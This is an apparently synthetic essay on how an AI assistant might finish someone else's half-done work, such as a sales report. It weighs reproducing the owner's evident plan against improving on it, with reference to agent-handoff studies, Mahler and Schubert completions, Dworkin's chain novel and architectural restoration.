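# Finishing another person's unfinished work: how an AI assistant should read and carry out the owner's intent

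## The problem of finishing someone else's work

People often hand over work before it is done. A composer goes blind with scores half sketched, or a programmer changes teams and leaves half a feature behind. Somebody else then has to finish the work and decide whose ideas about the finished version should count. This question is old in music, literature and architecture, but it has become an everyday one because people now give AI assistants half-written essays, programs and reports to finish. Harvard's D3 research institute summarised a 2025 study of ChatGPT use in which writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two thirds of those writing messages concerned existing text. Many of them asked for a critique or a summary, so the figure measures how often an assistant starts from a person's own material, not how often it has to finish it.

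Someone who starts afresh has only a request to go on. A finisher also has the partial work, which is everything that exists at the moment of takeover, including the draft and any notes, comments and earlier versions. The finisher can build on this work and also use it as evidence of what its owner wanted, often the best evidence available. These two uses conflict. Smoothing out an odd passage may improve the draft, but it also removes a clue to the owner's intent.

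In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a bare draft leaves out in software work. They interrupted AI coding agents at 181 points mid-task and had other agents take over. Some successors received only the files, while others also received the predecessor's full log or notes made from it. For one successor model, the median takeover took 99 steps with the files alone and 41 with the log. Across three models and all kinds of record, the reduction in steps ranged from 20% to 59%. The files were the same in each comparison, so the extra steps went into working out what the predecessor had done and why. Successors with only the files needed the most extra steps when the predecessor had just changed something in response to a failed test, because the files contained the change but no record of the failure. Success rates changed less, and for two of the three models the gains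 from notes were too small to separate from chance. At 61 of the 181 points, the problem was already solved and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution.

Even a good record does not guarantee a faithful continuation. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models 739 synthetic tasks in which earlier decisions limited what could properly come next. For example, a project brief might keep the plan a user had already chosen after the user changed the target region. With organised notes, the best model met about 93% of the individual requirements, but it met every requirement on only 52% of the tasks. With the complete history, it did so on 58%. The typical failure was therefore a slip or two in an otherwise correct continuation, which an owner can easily miss.

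In both studies, one AI agent took over from another, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as success. KC and Budathoki could run the official tests. When a person hands over an essay or a report, there is usually no such test, because the work is finished only when it is what that person wanted.

### A half-finished sales report

Suppose Mara works for a chain of shops and is writing a sales report on its four regions. She has written the sections on North and South. Each has a plain table that lists the stores alphabetically, with a total underneath that excludes returned goods. Under the second table, Mara has typed "East and West to do". She gives the file and the sales records to an assistant and asks it to finish the report.

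Mara is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the assistant acts. The word comes from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) describes an agent as someone who acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". That definition covers relations between persons, so it applies to an AI assistant only as an analogy. Anthropic has borrowed the word and counts itself, the operators who build products on its Claude models, and the end users as the models' principals. Mara's case is simpler because she both gives the instruction and owns the work. The *completion* is whatever the assistant adds or changes so that the report counts as finished.

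Mara's *plan* is what she meant to do next and how. It is fairly clear here, since she meant to add two more sections with the same sort of table and total. Her *aim* is what she wanted the finished report to achieve, and the file contains almost nothing about that. If store managers will use the report to look up their own shops, ordering by name is right. If a director will use it to decide which shops to close, it would be more useful to list the weakest shops first and include a figure for returned goods, because a region that sells a lot and takes a lot back can have the same total as one that sells less and takes nothing back. Her plan is the same in either case, but an assistant that followed it would hand in a different report from one that served the director's decision.

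An assistant normally does not know the owner's aim. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system typically lacks the reason for a task, even when the user has fully specified the request. In their example, a request to summarise a report may call for one format if the user is preparing for a meeting and another if the user is drafting a proposal. Colleagues can often infer the reason from shared experience, but an assistant seeing Mara's file for the first time has much less to infer it from.

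*Scope* is the set of changes that the principal has authorised, expressly or by clear implication. Open Casebook, a site for law teaching materials, uses a request to repair a car's brakes to consider whether the customer must authorise each turn of the socket wrench, and whether the request covers opening a laboratory for new braking technology. Under the Restatement, authority extends to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. By that standard, Mara has surely authorised the assistant to look up which stores belong to East. It is much harder to say whether she has authorised it to re-sort North and South, because the standard depends on her objectives as well as her instructions, and she didn't state her objectives.

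The assistant has three courses open to it.

If the assistant chooses *reproduction*, it completes the report following Mara's evident plan and style. All four sections list stores by name, leave returned goods out of the totals, and include no commentary. She can probably send the report the same afternoon. But if she left out the returned goods by mistake, the mistake is now in four sections instead of two.

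*Improvement* means departing from the evident plan to make the result better or to serve its aim better. The assistant might rank the stores by sales, add a column for returned goods and write a paragraph comparing the regions. Unlike someone starting from scratch, it must then either rebuild North and South to match, changing pages that Mara regarded as done, or leave them alone and hand back a report whose two halves aren't comparable.

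The remaining option is to add little and flag the rest. The assistant lists the East and West stores with whatever figures the records settle, leaves the two totals blank, and asks whether they should leave out returned goods, as North and South do. Mara has nothing to undo, but she can't send the report yet, and if the answer was obvious to her, she may wonder why she asked for help.

### Whether the owner can answer

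Much depends on whether Mara can answer questions or review the report. She may be at the next desk, or she may be on a plane, out of reach until morning but certain to read the report before it goes out. In other cases the owner is dead, as with most famous completions.

Eric Fenby's work with the composer Frederick Delius shows why it helps to consult the owner when possible. When Fenby offered his help in 1928, Delius was almost entirely paralysed and blind, but his mind was perfectly clear (Calder, 1997, *Obituary*). He had sketches, some nearly complete and some only a few bars on scraps of paper. *The Fenby Legacy* (1978) traces how the two men turned them into finished pieces. In *A Late Lark*, Fenby thought a violin solo gave away the climax too early and proposed a different note. Delius accepted the note but gave it to the tenor. For *A Song of Summer*, he told Fenby to work alone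 on the old material, then revised the result by dictation and restored music Fenby had cut. Nobody could have confidently predicted either correction from the sketches.

The source is a tribute that relies on Fenby's memory, because Delius's wife destroyed most of the sketches after his death. The conductor Thomas Beecham doubted that the last of the *Songs of Farewell* was Delius's unaided work, arguing that Delius would never have begun a piece in five-four time. Fenby thought Beecham didn't understand how proud Delius was. The disagreement is hard to settle now, even though Delius was in the room when the music was written down.

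An owner who is away but will see the result can still correct it. Arthur C. Clarke, ill and blocked, asked Frederik Pohl to finish the novel *The Last Theorem*, then reviewed and approved what Pohl had written. But owners can correct only what they notice. If the assistant counts returned goods in the East total without saying so, and Mara skims the page on her way to a meeting and misses it, that choice will stand even though she could have changed it.

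Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends once the agent learns that the principal has died. Whoever finishes a dead author's book therefore works with someone else's permission. James Patterson, for example, completed Michael Crichton's *Eruption* with the permission of Crichton's widow. In such cases, the owner whose intentions guide the work is no longer the principal who authorises it.

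The lessons from posthumous completions that apply to Mara's report are those about reading evidence. Wilkie Collins left detailed plans for the last third of *Blind Love*, and Walter Besant finished it. Jack London wrote 20,000 words of *The Assassination Bureau, Ltd* without finding a logical ending, so Robert L. Fish had to supply one. An assistant needs to know whether its position is more like Besant's or Fish's. Like them, it can find out by checking how far the notes and existing pages determine what comes next, and it risks mistaking its own taste for the owner's.

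Arguments from necessity apply less well when the owner is alive. Besant could not ask Collins questions, so he had to guess or stop, and only someone other than Collins could fill any gap left in the novel. Mara can fill a gap in her draft tomorrow, so leaving one does much less harm, and it is harder to defend a bold guess by saying there was no other way. She can also change her mind, and a new instruction from her overrides the draft, whereas Collins's notes were his final statement of what he wanted. A posthumous completion usually leaves the original manuscript in an archive, where scholars can consult it, but an assistant that works directly in Mara's only copy may leave no record of the original.

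### What the owner has not decided yet

Mara may not have a complete intention, although we have assumed so far that she does and that the difficulty is discovering it. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems for writing, coding, design and similar work. Their six-facet taxonomy sorts the systems by the assumptions about user intent built into each.

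| Facet | What it concerns | In Mara's report |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | How far the intent fixes the way to the result | "Show how the regions did" against "a table, stores by name" |
| Gap | Whether the intent settles the details still open | Returned goods in the last two totals |
| Commitment | Whether a mere desire or a settled intention lies behind it | Whether Mara would defend the order by name or drop it at a word |
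| Explicitness | Whether the user states it or the system must infer it | The note about East and West, against the layout of the tables |
| Provenance | Whether it comes from the user, the system or both | A chart that Mara wants only after the assistant has drawn one |
| Temporal scope | How long the system goes on acting on it | Whether the rule about returns still holds by the fourth region |

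Grain is close to the difference between aim and plan. The facet that matters most for finishing is the gap, and Ram and colleagues give it three possible values. A detail is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would satisfy the owner, as with the width of the columns in Mara's new tables. It is *underexpressed* when the owner has a definite answer but hasn't conveyed it. For example, Mara may know why she left out returned goods but hasn't said so. It is *indeterminate* when the owner has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them. Mara may never have thought about whether the report should end with a comparison of all four regions, and may still dislike the first one she sees.

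The philosopher Michael Bratman, on whom the taxonomy draws, held that intentions are ordinarily partial in this way, since people commit to an end and fill in the means as they go. An unfinished work is a plan stopped partway through that process, so its owner never decided some of what a finisher would like to recover.

Researchers design different experiments depending on which kind of gap they have in mind. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a model removes some details from a highly detailed image caption, so every missing detail has a right answer. An assistant must then recover the details from a simulated user who may run out of patience. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, start from the opposite assumption. Their example is a user who asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone. After seeing one draft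 that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing.

The simulated users in the study by Molinaro and colleagues cannot state a preference until the assistant shows it in a draft or asks about that specific possibility. When the researchers instructed one small model to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked clarifying questions that they could not answer, and the share of preferences it uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Another model, given the same instruction, offered concrete options and improved in creative writing. Because the simulator assumes that users cannot state their preferences at first, these scores cannot show how often real people are undecided. A separate trial with 75 human participants is better evidence that the problem is real. They were more satisfied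 and finished sooner with a model trained on this approach. Molinaro and colleagues also cite 2008 research by Bond and colleagues, in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important.

The taxonomy has a similar limit. Ram and colleagues coded what each system's designers had assumed about intent, since a paper about a system cannot show what its users were thinking. They also selected systems for open-ended work, where undecided users are most likely. Indeterminate and underconstrained gaps account for a large part of the collection, which shows that designers expect incomplete intent, but not how common it is among people who hand over half a report.

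They also observe that almost none of the 198 systems distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. In a draft the two look identical. Mara may have insisted on ordering the stores by name, or she may have pasted the list as it came and meant to sort it later. They add that when a user picks from candidates a system offers, different candidates would have produced a different intent. Ram and colleagues warn that people can come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. If Mara reads a report that ends with a comparison of the regions and says this is just what she wanted, she may be right about what she wants now but mistaken about what she wanted when she typed "East and West to do".

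## The case for reproducing what the owner evidently intended

Mara may not have settled everything about her report, but she has written two of its four sections, and the case for reproduction starts from those. The argument is that the report remains hers while somebody else works on it, and that the half she has written reveals a plan, most clearly in the choices she has made the same way twice. On this view, the finisher's job is to carry out that plan, and even a finisher who could have planned a better report has no say in it.

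Some musicians who finish dead composers' scores hold a strong form of this view, in which a gift for invention hinders the finisher. In *Finished business*, Brian Newbould (1992) looks back on completing several Schubert symphonies. At the first broadcast of one of these completions, two established composers, Iain Hamilton and Lennox Berkeley, told him that they could not have done the job. Newbould thought this was because a composer would have to set aside his own inventive personality and adopt someone else's. He had composed so little himself that he hardly had this difficulty.

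### What Mahler left and what Cooke added

Gustav Mahler drafted his Tenth Symphony in the summer of 1910 and died the following May. Dömling's *Zu Deryck Cookes Ausgabe der X. Symphonie Gustav Mahlers* describes the stages in which he worked. He made sketches, then a short score (a condensed version on a few staves, with the notes but few of the instruments), then a draft full score, and finally a fair copy. He left the Tenth about halfway between the short score and the draft full score.

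Deryck Cooke, a musicologist at the BBC, transcribed the manuscript for the Mahler centenary in 1960. According to *Musica et Artes* (2014), he was surprised to find that the music ran without a break from the first bar to the last, though in places it consisted of only a single melodic line. The composer David Matthews and his brother Colin later helped Cooke revise his score. David Matthews describes the state of each movement in *Visiting Composer David Matthews on Mahler 10*.

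| Movement | What Mahler left | What Cooke did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adagio | A draft full score, playable more or less as it stands | Tidied it |
| 2. Scherzo | A full-score sketch, fairly complete for about half its length and often very thin after that | Filled out the texture, often with counterpoint made from Mahler's own themes |
| 3. Purgatorio | About 30 bars in full score, then a short score with useful hints of instruments; for the repeat, only the words "da capo" | Orchestrated the rest and repeated the opening literally |
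| 4 and 5 | A short score with a few hints of instruments | Orchestrated both movements entirely |

Some revisions to Cooke's completion of Mahler's Tenth Symphony recovered decisions Mahler had made. Cooke's 1964 version used a fairly small orchestra to save money, and its last two movements did not sound much like Mahler. The revisers enlarged the orchestra because the manuscript implied a larger one. They made other choices by analogy. Mahler had crossed out the tuba in his draft of the first movement of *Das Lied von der Erde*, a late work that the Tenth's fourth movement resembles. The revisers therefore kept the tuba silent in the fourth movement until the closing section, where it enters dramatically. David Matthews says they thought Mahler would have appreciated this, which is a claim about Mahler's taste rather than about what he had planned.

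Cooke insisted that he had not completed the symphony. In the 1960 broadcast, which Gramophone's *Mahler Symphony No 10* quotes, he called his score an orchestral realisation of Mahler's "first, unrevised draft". He gave two reasons in his preface to the published score, quoted by Dömling. Unlike Mozart's Requiem, the symphony had no structural gaps that needed free composition. And nobody but Mahler could truly complete it, because he would have refined a thousand details, lengthened, cut or moved phrases, and scored the whole as only he could. Where Mahler had made a full score, the printed edition marks Cooke's additions in small type. Elsewhere it prints Mahler's short score beneath Cooke's version, so a reader can compare them bar by bar.

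### The ban and the refusals

Mahler's widow, Alma, had agreed to an illustrated talk, but the BBC broadcast nearly the whole symphony in December 1960, and she banned further performances. According to Colin Matthews's booklet note, reprinted in Grigorian's *Mahler*, she did so seemingly at the urging of the conductor Bruno Walter and without having heard any of the music. Another conductor, Harold Byrns, eventually persuaded her to listen to a tape. She asked to hear it twice, and in May 1963 she gave Cooke "full permission" for performances anywhere. Dömling wonders how she heard it at all, given reports that she was deaf by then. Her decisions settled whether Cooke could go on, but they are poor evidence of what Mahler intended, since she imposed the ban without hearing the music and lifted it because the music moved her.

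Even with permission, some conductors would not go beyond the first movement. *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* (2014) names Leonard Bernstein, Georg Solti, Pierre Boulez and Bernard Haitink among them. Erwin Ratz, chief editor of the complete edition of Mahler's works, tried to stop performances of the rest permanently. According to Tony Duggan's *The Mahler Symphonies*, Bernstein believed that Mahler could never have finished the Tenth because he had said it all in the Ninth. Duggan also reports that the philosopher Theodor Adorno compared the manuscript to a master's sketches for an unfinished picture, which a person who understood them would rather study in private than hang on the wall.

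Duggan replies that playing the Adagio alone shows even less regard for Mahler's intentions. He has a point, since the manuscript plainly contains a symphony in five movements. Adorno's position is at least consistent, and so was Walter's if Ratz was right that Walter opposed publishing even the Adagio.

### The symphony Mahler would have finished

Mahler would have changed the draft, so even if Cooke read every note of it correctly, a score faithful to it may differ from the symphony Mahler was going to write.

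Duggan plays this down, saying that Mahler never altered the basic structure of a work once he had set it down from start to finish. But David Matthews points out that Mahler restructured the Scherzo of the Ninth Symphony in his last winter, when it was already in draft full score, and expects that he would have treated the Tenth's second movement the same way. In *Tempo Relationships in the Adagio of Mahler's Tenth Symphony*, Colin Matthews (2025) suspects that Mahler would have substantially revised even the Adagio, which almost everyone else regards as complete. Its climax reached its present form very late, after at least three earlier attempts, and he doubts that Mahler had yet considered how it affected the rest of the movement.

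The Adagio also lacks things that were obvious to Mahler. He wrote 23 tempo directions in the Adagio of the Ninth and only seven in this one, presumably because he meant to add the rest in the fair copy. Colin Matthews thinks conductors now play the opening melody much too slowly as a result. He suggests his own speeds, but admits he might think quite differently on another day.

Cooke replied that all of the main melody and about 90 per cent of the harmony and counterpoint were "pure Mahler", and that the music was strong enough to survive conjectural scoring. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the draft isn't worth hearing, but it doesn't address the objection about revision, because Mahler could have revised the 90 per cent as well. John Quinn, in MusicWeb International's *Symphony No. 10 in F sharp*, adds that Mahler regularly revised his symphonies after hearing them, yet audiences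 accept the Ninth as it stands even though he never heard it. The comparison helps only a little, since Mahler got as far as a fair copy of the Ninth.

Cooke's better answer is the name he gave his score, "a performing version of the draft". He claimed to be faithful to the point Mahler had reached, not to the symphony he would have finished. This gives up a good deal, but claiming more would mean predicting Mahler's revisions, and people who know the music well disagree even about their direction. Cooke expected Mahler to enrich the draft. The conductor Riccardo Chailly, who has studied Mahler's changes to the Second and Fifth symphonies, says in *Mahler's Symphony No 10* that Mahler only ever took things away. Clinton Carpenter, who made his own version before Cooke, found too little of Mahler's usual counterpoint in the draft and added a great deal, borrowing melodies from the earlier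 symphonies on the grounds that Mahler regularly did so. Joe Wheeler, working at about the same time, added only enough to make the score intelligible. Readers can see where Cooke guessed by comparing his score with Mahler's. If he had tried to anticipate the revisions, his guesses would have affected every page, including those Mahler had written out in full.

### Schubert's piano sketch

Newbould had less to work from when he took up the Schubert symphony catalogued as D 936A. Schubert sketched it in piano score in the last weeks of his life, in 1828. For most of the twentieth century, scholars thought its pages belonged to an earlier symphony. They recognised only in 1978 that the folder containing them held sketches for three symphonies. Alan George, who has handled the manuscript, lists some of the difficulties in MusicWeb International's *Schubert* (2025), including working out where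 each passage belongs, reading Schubert's shorthand and finding the repeat marks. A librarian had also numbered the pages wrongly.

Mogoșan (2022), in *Schubert's "Tenth"*, finds that Schubert wrote out the themes fluently but that the joins between them are often missing. The first movement has two main themes, a slow funeral march for trombones and a fast ending. By convention both should return before the end, but in the sketch they do not. Newbould brought them back with good reason, because Schubert often left this return out of his sketches for works he went on to finish, since it largely repeats earlier music in a different key. The conductor Peter Gülke refused to compose on Schubert's behalf, so he orchestrated the ideas in the order of the manuscript and left out the return. In *Rendering*, Luciano Berio joined the fragments with music that is audibly his own.

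Newbould aimed to complete the symphony "as Schubert himself might have done". This is more ambitious than Cooke's aim because it extends to decisions that Schubert had not yet made, or at least had not written down. While working on the last movement, Schubert jotted down a new melody for the slow movement. Newbould brought it back later in the slow movement, arguing that Schubert could not have let such a treasure be heard only once. He may be right, but anyone who loved the melody would want to believe the same. In 1992 he still wished he could know what structure Schubert had in mind for the first movement, though he had found no solution he trusted more than his own.

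Someone who knows an author's style well can still misjudge what the author intended. One conductor changed small details in a Newbould score because they were "not Schubertian", and most of what he changed was Schubert's own. Mogoșan argues that the earlier symphonies are not enough of a model for finishing the last movement, where Schubert was attempting denser counterpoint than in any of them. A finisher who relies on an author's habits is likely to remove whatever the author was trying for the first time.

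### Robert Jordan's last book

The fantasy novelist Robert Jordan died in 2007, before finishing the last volume of *The Wheel of Time*. He left some completed scenes, including the ending, along with outlines, notes and dictated passages. His widow and editor, Harriet McDougal, asked Brandon Sanderson to finish the book. The single volume Jordan planned became three, which came out between 2009 and 2013.

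Sanderson reproduced much of Jordan's plan but only some of his manner. He used Jordan's ending almost unchanged, worked the other finished scenes into the books and followed the outlines where they existed. He did not copy Jordan's prose. In the foreword to *The Gathering Storm*, the first of the three books, he explains that he adapted his own style to suit the series, and he compares himself to a new director taking over part of a film with the same actors and script. His priority was staying true to the characters.

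The notes also had gaps. Sanderson has said that they covered one leading character, Egwene, much more fully than another, Perrin, whose story in the second book is largely Sanderson's work. Some notes listed alternatives that Jordan had not chosen between, so Sanderson had to choose. He has also conceded that he got a third character, the joking gambler Mat, wrong in *The Gathering Storm*. Readers could compare him with the Mat of eleven earlier novels, and many had already complained. The problem was Mat's voice, which an outline could not supply even when followed correctly.

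### Two theories of an author's intention

Cooke, Newbould and Sanderson all appeal to what an author intended. Philosophers of literature disagree about how that intention affects a work's meaning. Actual intentionalists hold that a work means what its author intended it to mean. E. D. Hirsch defended a version of this view in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), and more moderate defenders, such as Noël Carroll, add that the text must be able to support the intended meaning.

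In a 1992 essay, Jerrold Levinson proposed an alternative called hypothetical intentionalism, which holds that a literary work means whatever an appropriately informed audience would be most justified in thinking the author intended. The audience may use the text, the author's other works and public facts about the author, but not the author's private statements of what the work means. If the evidence supports two hypotheses equally, the audience may prefer the one that makes the work better.

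Both theories are about finished works, so a finisher has to extend them to pages that do not exist yet. They give different advice when the best-supported hypothesis turns out to be false. In bar 74 of Mahler's Adagio, the draft full score has a B in the bass, and the published editions followed it. In 1998 the conductor Justin Brown pointed out to Colin Matthews that the chord was unlike any other accompanying chord in the movement. Mahler's two earlier sketches have a C sharp there, and he had evidently misread his own handwriting when copying. Following the latest source is usually sensible, but here it led the editors to the wrong note. Other cases remain unresolved, such as bars 170 and 171, where Matthews sees another plain copying mistake but Dömling finds that explanation hard to accept.

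A finisher succeeds by producing what the owner actually intended. If the assistant reasons well but Mara meant something else, the report is still wrong. But a finisher has only evidence of the owner's intention, so in practice it has to follow the best-supported hypothesis, roughly as Levinson describes. His theory fits badly in setting aside private statements. He does this because he thinks literature differs from ordinary conversation, where people do want to know what the speaker meant. A sales report is much closer to conversation, and Mara's private notes, or her answer to a question, are the best evidence available.

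His tie-breaker is also risky for a finisher to use. Cooke thought the sources could not settle whether the second violins should play C sharp or C natural in bars 187 to 193 of the Adagio, and he chose C sharp because it "sounded better". Colin Matthews has since examined the sketches in detail and is almost certain that Mahler wanted C natural.

If the owner had not yet decided, the finisher can still use Levinson's method to estimate what the owner would probably have chosen. This is a prediction, like the one Newbould made about the returning melody, and the finisher should not present it as the owner's decision.

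### What reproduction requires for Mara's report

The assistant writes East and West in the same format as North and South, which it leaves unchanged. Two sections are a small sample of anyone's habits, so if the assistant has access to Mara's earlier reports, it reads those too, much as Cooke's collaborators looked to *Das Lied von der Erde*. In a short note outside the report, it tells her that it left returned goods out of the new totals because she had done so twice.

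The records may also contain something that her plan does not cover. For example, a store in West may have closed halfway through the period, with no similar case in North or South. The assistant can list the store with the others if that seems to be what Mara would most likely do, but it should tell her that it made this choice itself.

The assistant should not try to anticipate Mara's revisions. She may well mean to re-sort all four tables by sales before she sends the report, just as Mahler meant to go back to his draft. But she can still do it, and four tables in the same format will be easy to re-sort. The strongest objection to Cooke is therefore much weaker here, provided she does look again. David Matthews saw that the more Mahlerian the score sounded, the more easily audiences would forget they were listening to a draft. Four matching sections also look finished, so nothing on the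 page will remind Mara to go back to the first two if she had meant to.

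## The case for improving on the unfinished work

Mara wanted a report that people could use, not four matching tables for their own sake. People plan with the information they have at the time, and she may have chosen to list the stores by name before she looked closely at the figures for East and West. If the assistant has read all the records and can see that another layout would serve readers better, copying hers would follow her plan at the expense of its purpose.

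This argument holds even if the finisher is no cleverer than the owner. Owners revise their own work, as Mahler would have revised the Tenth, so a finisher who preserves every choice in a draft may treat as settled what the owner still considered provisional. Where the owner decided nothing, the finisher has nothing to reproduce. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in an extract printed in Critical Inquiry (1982), observes that lawyers accept that legislators had no intention either way on many points of a statute, and that on others nobody can discover what they intended. Somebody still has to choose in these cases, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't choose the best option available.

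AI models solve some problems more often when they start from scratch than when they build on a partial attempt. Developers also ask them to consider the deeper goals behind a request.

### Dworkin's chain novel

Dworkin developed a version of this view for judges, who have to decide new cases in a way that continues the old ones. In *Natural Law Revisited* (1982), he imagines a group of novelists writing a book in turn. The first writes an opening chapter and sends it to the second, who adds another and passes both on. Each must make the book the best single novel it can be, so everyone after the first must interpret the chapters they receive, deciding what the characters are really like, what the theme is, and which devices to extend or drop. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) quotes Cass Sunstein, who describes this as a duty of fidelity that forbids a writer who receives the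 opening of a romance from turning it into science fiction.

Dworkin judges an interpretation by two standards. *Fit* is how much of the existing text the interpretation explains without dismissing parts as accidents. *Justification* is how good the work is when read that way. Suppose a novelist is continuing *A Christmas Carol* from its first chapters and wonders whether Scrooge was born wicked or was corrupted by a greedy society. If the text rules out one reading, the novelist must use the other, but if both fit equally well, the novelist picks whichever makes the better book. That choice will probably depend on what the novelist believes about real people.

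The two standards can also conflict. The chapters may slightly favour corruption while the novelist finds inborn wickedness truer to life. Dworkin allows the novelist to choose wickedness, even though this means treating some earlier incidents as "mistakes". The novelist has to judge whether a book with a truer picture of human nature and a few mistakes is better, on the whole, than a more consistent book with a shallower picture. Consistency counts in that judgment because it makes a novel better.

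For everyday use, Dworkin suggests a rough threshold of fit, above which only quality matters, though a far better interpretation may not need to fit as closely. Solum (2010), in *The Unity of Interpretation*, traces how the balance between fit and justification shifted over Dworkin's career. His early work seemed to have two steps, first finding the rules that fit and then choosing the best justified. By *Law's Empire* (1986), justification alone decided the interpretation, and fit only identified what needed justifying.

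Some critics say that a high threshold of fit makes the law unacceptably conservative, according to *Coherentist Methodology is Morally Better Than Either its Proponents Or its Critics* (2015). In *The Importance of Humility in Judicial Review*, McConnell (1997) complains instead that he can find no important controversial case in which fit kept Dworkin from the answer Dworkin preferred. McConnell's complaint matters more for someone finishing another person's work, because if the threshold drops whenever the alternative is attractive enough, it will seldom stop anyone who is pleased with an idea.

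Dworkin's test still helps distinguish between two possible changes to Mara's report. Ranking the stores by sales fits poorly because the assistant would have to treat the alphabetical order in both of the tables she finished as a mistake. Adding a closing paragraph that compares the regions fits much better because it contradicts nothing she wrote, though fit alone can't show that she wants either change.

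Nobody owns the chain novel, which also weakens its analogy to the report. Each writer has the same instruction and the same standing, and Dworkin tells judges to look beyond their predecessors' states of mind to what those predecessors have collectively done. But an assistant finishing Mara's report needs to know her state of mind.

Dworkin argued for looking past what authors specifically had in mind. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* discusses his argument in connection with the American constitution's ban on cruel punishments. The framers may have had particular punishments in mind, but they may also have meant to forbid whatever really is cruel. According to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Dworkin wanted judges to follow the best understanding of the framers' values rather than the framers' own understanding. This is close to putting aim above plan. It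 works for the constitution because the framers wrote the value down, which Mara did not do.

### Fish's objection

The legal scholar Sanford Levinson (1984) described in Partisan Review a dispute between Dworkin and the literary theorist Stanley Fish over the chain novel. Dworkin held that the first novelist is almost free and the later ones are increasingly confined, until little choice remains by the twelfth or thirteenth chapter. Fish thought this constraint was imaginary. He replied that the last writer has to read the earlier chapters before they can constrain anything, and that another conscientious reader might interpret them differently.

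In *What makes an interpretation acceptable*, Fish uses arguments about Blake's "The Tyger" to deny that a poem's words and background are independent facts against which a reading can be tested, as critics usually assume. He argues that text, context and interpretation "emerge together", and that one reading prevails over another because people have come to see the facts from within its assumptions.

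Mara's totals illustrate his point, because an assistant's reading of them depends on a purpose it didn't find in the tables. If it expects store managers to read the report, it sees two totals that leave out returned goods and infers a rule, but if it expects the director to read the report, it may see the same totals as an oversight and conclude that a corrected report fits Mara's intentions better.

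The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* explains that, for Fish, training in "interpretive communities" constrains what readers can say, because members already share standards and purposes when they start to read. An AI assistant that has learned a great deal about how people write reports may still know nothing about how people in Mara's office write them.

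Dworkin answered that he had never needed an objective reading. According to Sanford Levinson, Dworkin said he was describing interpretation and called the whole issue of objectivity a kind of fake. People constantly judge one reading to be better than another, and they distinguish interpreting a text from inventing one. Dworkin thought Fish had no way to explain that distinction. He also accepted that some questions have no best answer. In *Natural Law Revisited* he gives the example of whether Hamlet and Ophelia were lovers before the play begins, and he thinks the answer makes no difference to the play's value. The choice of column widths in Mara's tables is a more ordinary question with no best answer.

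Barzun (2023), in *Clash of the Titans*, thinks the two men often talked past each other and that neither gave a satisfying answer to the real question between them, whether ideas make a difference in law. For a finisher, the most useful part of Dworkin's answer is his argument in *Law's Empire* that a person's convictions about fit can check their convictions about value if the two are independent enough. That seems right, but it also means the check fails when they aren't. For example, an assistant that first decides ranked tables are better, and then searches North and South for signs that Mara would agree, will probably find some.

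### Reading a work as the best it could be

Some philosophers of art give value a larger role than Jerrold Levinson does, who uses it only as a tie-breaker. According to the *value-maximising* theory, which Stephen Davies has defended, the main point of interpreting literature is to find the reading that makes the work most rewarding as literature, among those that its text and the conventions of its time allow. The author's intention has no special authority on this theory.

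Noël Carroll objects to value-maximising interpretation using the example of Ed Wood's *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, a cheap science-fiction film full of continuity errors. If Wood had made the errors deliberately, the film would be a clever attack on Hollywood conventions, so a value-maximiser seems obliged to read it that way. But Wood was trying to make an ordinary film and doing it badly. A defender could say that an audience who enjoys the film as parody loses nothing. Somebody finishing the film can't use that defence, because they have to shoot the next scene either with more errors, as a parody needs, or without them, as Wood would have wanted.

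### Viollet-le-Duc and the complete building

Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, who restored many of France's medieval buildings in the nineteenth century, defended improvement. In the eighth volume of his dictionary of French architecture, he defined restoration as returning a building to a complete state that may never have existed at any one time. A cathedral that took two centuries to build might never have had a single finished design, and it had to remain usable. He therefore rejected rigid rules. If thirteenth-century builders had added gutters to a twelfth-century church, he would not remove them just to recover the older cornice. He advised restorers to put themselves in the original architect's place and imagine what that architect would do if he came back to life and received the modern brief.

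At Notre-Dame in Paris, Viollet-le-Duc built a spire taller and more elaborate than the medieval one, which had come down in the eighteenth century. At Carcassonne he gave towers steep slate roofs that critics thought belonged in northern France. John Ruskin had already condemned all restoration in *The Seven Lamps of Architecture* (1849), calling it the most total destruction a building can suffer and comparing it to raising the dead. He thought restorers could never recall the spirit of the original workman and destroyed the old surface in trying. The second objection is more damaging to Viollet-le-Duc. Unlike Cooke, who left Mahler's draft intact, a mason who replaces a worn carving with a better one destroys the evidence of what the carver wanted.

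Fire destroyed Notre-Dame's spire in April 2019. After some talk of a contemporary design, France rebuilt Viollet-le-Duc's version, and the cathedral reopened in December 2024. People had come to regard his addition as part of the building they wanted back. Its popularity was a good reason to rebuild it, but isn't evidence of whether the medieval builders would have liked it.

### The Sagrada Família

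Antoni Gaudí improved on another architect's unfinished work. When he took over the Sagrada Família in Barcelona in 1883, Francisco de Paula del Villar had begun the crypt of a conventional neo-Gothic church. Gaudí finished the crypt and redesigned almost everything above it. He died in 1926 with most of the church unbuilt. Ten years later, at the start of the Spanish Civil War, attackers burned his drawings and smashed his plaster models.

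Gaudí's successors had the broken models, some published drawings and photographs. In his last years he made his forms from a few kinds of regular surface, such as the hyperboloid, so they could work out the geometry of a much larger piece from a fragment. The architect Mark Burry and his colleagues later used computers to find the surfaces that matched the fragments. They were reproducing Gaudí's design, and had fairly good evidence for it where enough plaster survived.

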